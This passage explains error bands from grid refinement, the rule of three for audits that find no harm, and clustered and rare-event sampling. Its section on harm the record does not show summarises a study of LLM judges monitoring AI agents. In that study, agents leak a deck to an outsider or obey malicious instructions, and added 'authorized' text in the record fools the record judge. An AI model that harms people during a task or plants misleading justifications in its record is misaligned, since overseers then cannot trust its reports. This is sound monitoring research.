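3. She calculates the *grid convergence index*, an error band for the finest run as a percentage of its result: 1.25 × (8/49) / (2^*p* − 1) = 20%.

She should report a highest exposure of 49 with an error band of 20%, or about 39 to 59. The band extends above the limit of 50, so she cannot conclude from the model that nobody is injured, even though every run stayed below 50.

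Patrick Roache proposed the index in *Perspective* so that engineers would report refinement studies uniformly. The 1.25 is a safety factor, and it rises to 3 if only two grids are available. For comparison, NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* describes an air inlet simulation with three results of 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050. The observed order is 1.79, the extrapolated value is 0.97130 and the index is only 0.1%.

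The safety factor strongly affects how often an error estimate covers the true error. Phillips and Roy (2014), in *Richardson Extrapolation-based Discretization Uncertainty Estimation for Computational Fluid Dynamics*, compared about 1.6 million error estimates with the true errors, which they knew from exact solutions or a much finer run. Without a safety factor, the estimate was at least as large as the true error in only 49.8% of cases. One rule they tested, which uses a factor of 1.25 if the observed order is close to the order that theory predicts and 3 otherwise, raised this to 95.8%. If theory predicts an order of 2 for the town's model, an observed order of 1 is well short of it, so this rule would use a factor of 3. The band would then extend 24 units on either side and run from 25 to 73.

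### When apparent convergence misleads

Refinement removes only the error that comes from the grid. If the model leaves out the town's buildings, finer cells will bring its estimate closer to the exposure in a town without buildings. The grid convergence index doesn't cover this kind of error, according to the Journal of Fluids Engineering, so the analyst still needs measurements to compare with the model.

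A stable total is also weak evidence that the peak has converged. Phillips and Roy found that values at single points converge much more slowly than totals. Atkins (2018), in *Convergence Analysis of Turbulent Flow Solutions*, explains that a total may cross the true value several times as the grid gets finer, because errors in different places cancel. An analyst who stopped at a crossing would think the model had converged. Atkins compared three established programs on the same wing section, using up to seven grids. Some results seemed to follow a steady trend until he looked at the finest grids alone, and the programs approached similar but not identical answers. The analyst should therefore run the study on the highest exposure rather than the town's mean.

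Even the value at a single point can mislead if the point lies near a sharp edge. *One Possible Pitfall with Current Practice in Grid-Convergence* warns that such a value may change greatly between grids or not at all, depending on where the grid points fall. If a plume is 30 m wide and misses every grid point, all three runs may show a harmless value of 7 at the houses beneath it.

Refining a grid unevenly can produce a false order of convergence. Salas's *Some Observations on Grid Convergence* gives an example in which the true order was about 2.2, but three grids with cells of different proportions gave 9.94. If each refinement halved the cell width, using 9.94 instead of 2.2 would make the error band more than 250 times too narrow. Salas also notes that researchers commonly publish refinement studies that do not show convergence.

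One common check adds no evidence if the analyst calculated the order from the same three runs. The NPARC Alliance compares the index for the two finer grids with the index for the two coarser ones, and treats a ratio near 1 as a sign that the grids are fine enough. When the order comes from those runs, the ratio always equals the finest result divided by the middle one, so it is near 1 whenever those two results are similar. In the inlet example, it is 0.97050 / 0.96854 = 1.002.

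A fourth run can test the extrapolation. If the order of 1 is right, the town's model should give about 53 with 50 m cells. A result of 49 or 60 would show that the extrapolation was wrong. But a fourth run may take more computing time than the first three together, and the expected order may appear only on very fine grids. The NASA researcher David Lockard cites a review which found that simulations of steady flow often show the expected order only when the error is as small as 0.1%.

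### What a clean audit supports

If an auditor checks 300 residents at random and finds no harm, she can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of residents are harmed. If 1% were harmed, a random sample of 300 would miss them all only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9%). Up to 100 people in the town could still be harmed. Medical researchers call this shortcut, which estimates the upper bound as 3/*n* after *n* checks find no harm, the *rule of three*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30.

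| Random checks, none finding harm | Most residents harmed (95% confidence) | People in the town |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |

The 200 injured people in the town are 2% of its residents, so checking 150 residents at random would miss them all about 5% of the time. If only one resident were injured, the auditor would have to check 9,500 of the 10,000 to be 95% sure of finding that person.

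If she wants 99% confidence instead, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, and 300 checks that find no harm support a limit of about 1.5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends choosing the confidence level to suit the study. If she finds that one of the 300 residents was harmed, the 95% limit rises to about 1.6%.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also works for subgroups. If 60 of the 300 people were over 70, the limit for that group would be 5%, five times the limit for the whole town.

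#### Clustered harm and rare catastrophes

These figures assume that the auditor picks each resident independently. Suppose the residents live in 100 apartment blocks of 100 people each, and a leak harms everyone in one block. To save travel, the auditor visits ten blocks at random and checks 30 people in each. Her 300 checks have a 90% chance of missing the affected block. If she instead checks three people in every block, she is certain to find the harm. An auditor who knows how harm might cluster, whether by building, by hour or by type of customer, should therefore spread her checks across all the clusters.

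Random checks reveal little about rare catastrophes. By the rule of three, showing that a plant's yearly chance of a catastrophic release is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 plant-years without one. Engineers can learn much more by testing the parts that would have to fail. Suppose a release happens only if a valve sticks and an alarm also fails, and the plant needs them about once a year. If each part passes 300 realistic tests without a failure, its chance of failing is at most about 1%. If the failures are independent, the chance that both parts fail is at most about 1 in 10,000. This takes only 600 tests, but the bound doesn't hold if one power cut can disable both parts, so the engineers should also test them together with the power cut.

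### Harm that the record does not show

An audit can find only harm that shows up in its evidence, which for AI agents is usually a record of their actions and messages. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, compared this record with the environment an agent leaves behind. In their example, an agent emails a slide deck to the group its user named. The record looks routine, but the group's membership list, which appears only in the environment, includes an outsider.

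They used a language model as the judge in both cases. One judge read the record, while the other inspected the changed environment without seeing the record. They then counted how often at least one of the two detected a confirmed harm:

| Test environments | Confirmed harms | Record alone | Environment alone | Either judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system and web browser | 66 | 53% | 91% | 94% |
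| General computer use | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |

The 94% applies only to the first two environments and excludes cases where a judge gave no verdict. The environment judge gave no verdict in 26 of the 75 browser cases. The type of test also affected the results. In the first row, many tasks varied the route to the harm, for example by sending a stolen file to a different folder, which can make the record look harmless. In the second row, people had labelled the harms by reading the record, which probably favoured the record judge.

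Using both judges also increased false alarms from 6 to 15 of the 86 harmless cases, and neither judge caught 18 of the 127 harms. The environment judge tended to miss cases in which an agent obeyed a malicious instruction but changed nothing. It also missed a deleted file because it could not tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. An auditor can fix the second problem by saving a copy of the environment before the agent starts.

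One judge given both kinds of evidence did no better than two separate judges. In the general computer-use tests, the combined judge made about half as many tool calls as the environment judge (12.6 against 24.1 per case), apparently because having the record made it investigate less. The record can also mislead a judge. When Setia and colleagues kept an agent's actions the same but added text saying that the task was authorized, the record judge detected only one of six cases, down from four. The environment judge detected all six both times. Six cases are too few to rule out chance, but the result is a good reason not to rely on an agent's own account.

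If a check catches only 53% of harms, 300 clean checks support a limit of about 1.9% instead of 1%. If it catches 94%, the limit is about 1.1%. Both figures assume that every harm is equally easy to detect, so they don't cover a kind of harm that the judges always miss.

### The resolution statement

A guarantee should come with a short statement of what its variables cannot show. For the plant in the town, it could read:

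| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Units averaged over | All 10,000 residents. The model does not represent individual homes. |
| Time window | One calendar month. The guarantee does not cover shorter bursts. |
| Assumed peak | No resident's exposure exceeds 9.4 times the mean (the measured peaking factor of 7.1, multiplied by the allowances for unmeasured homes and instrument error), so the limit on the mean is 5.3. |
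| Unresolved processes | Gas collecting indoors, and plumes narrower than 100 m. |
| Observation that would void it | Any home with a monthly exposure above 9.4 times the mean, or any change that lets the system choose where the plant releases gas. |

The statement should also specify who will look for that observation and how quickly the plant must cut its releases if they find it.
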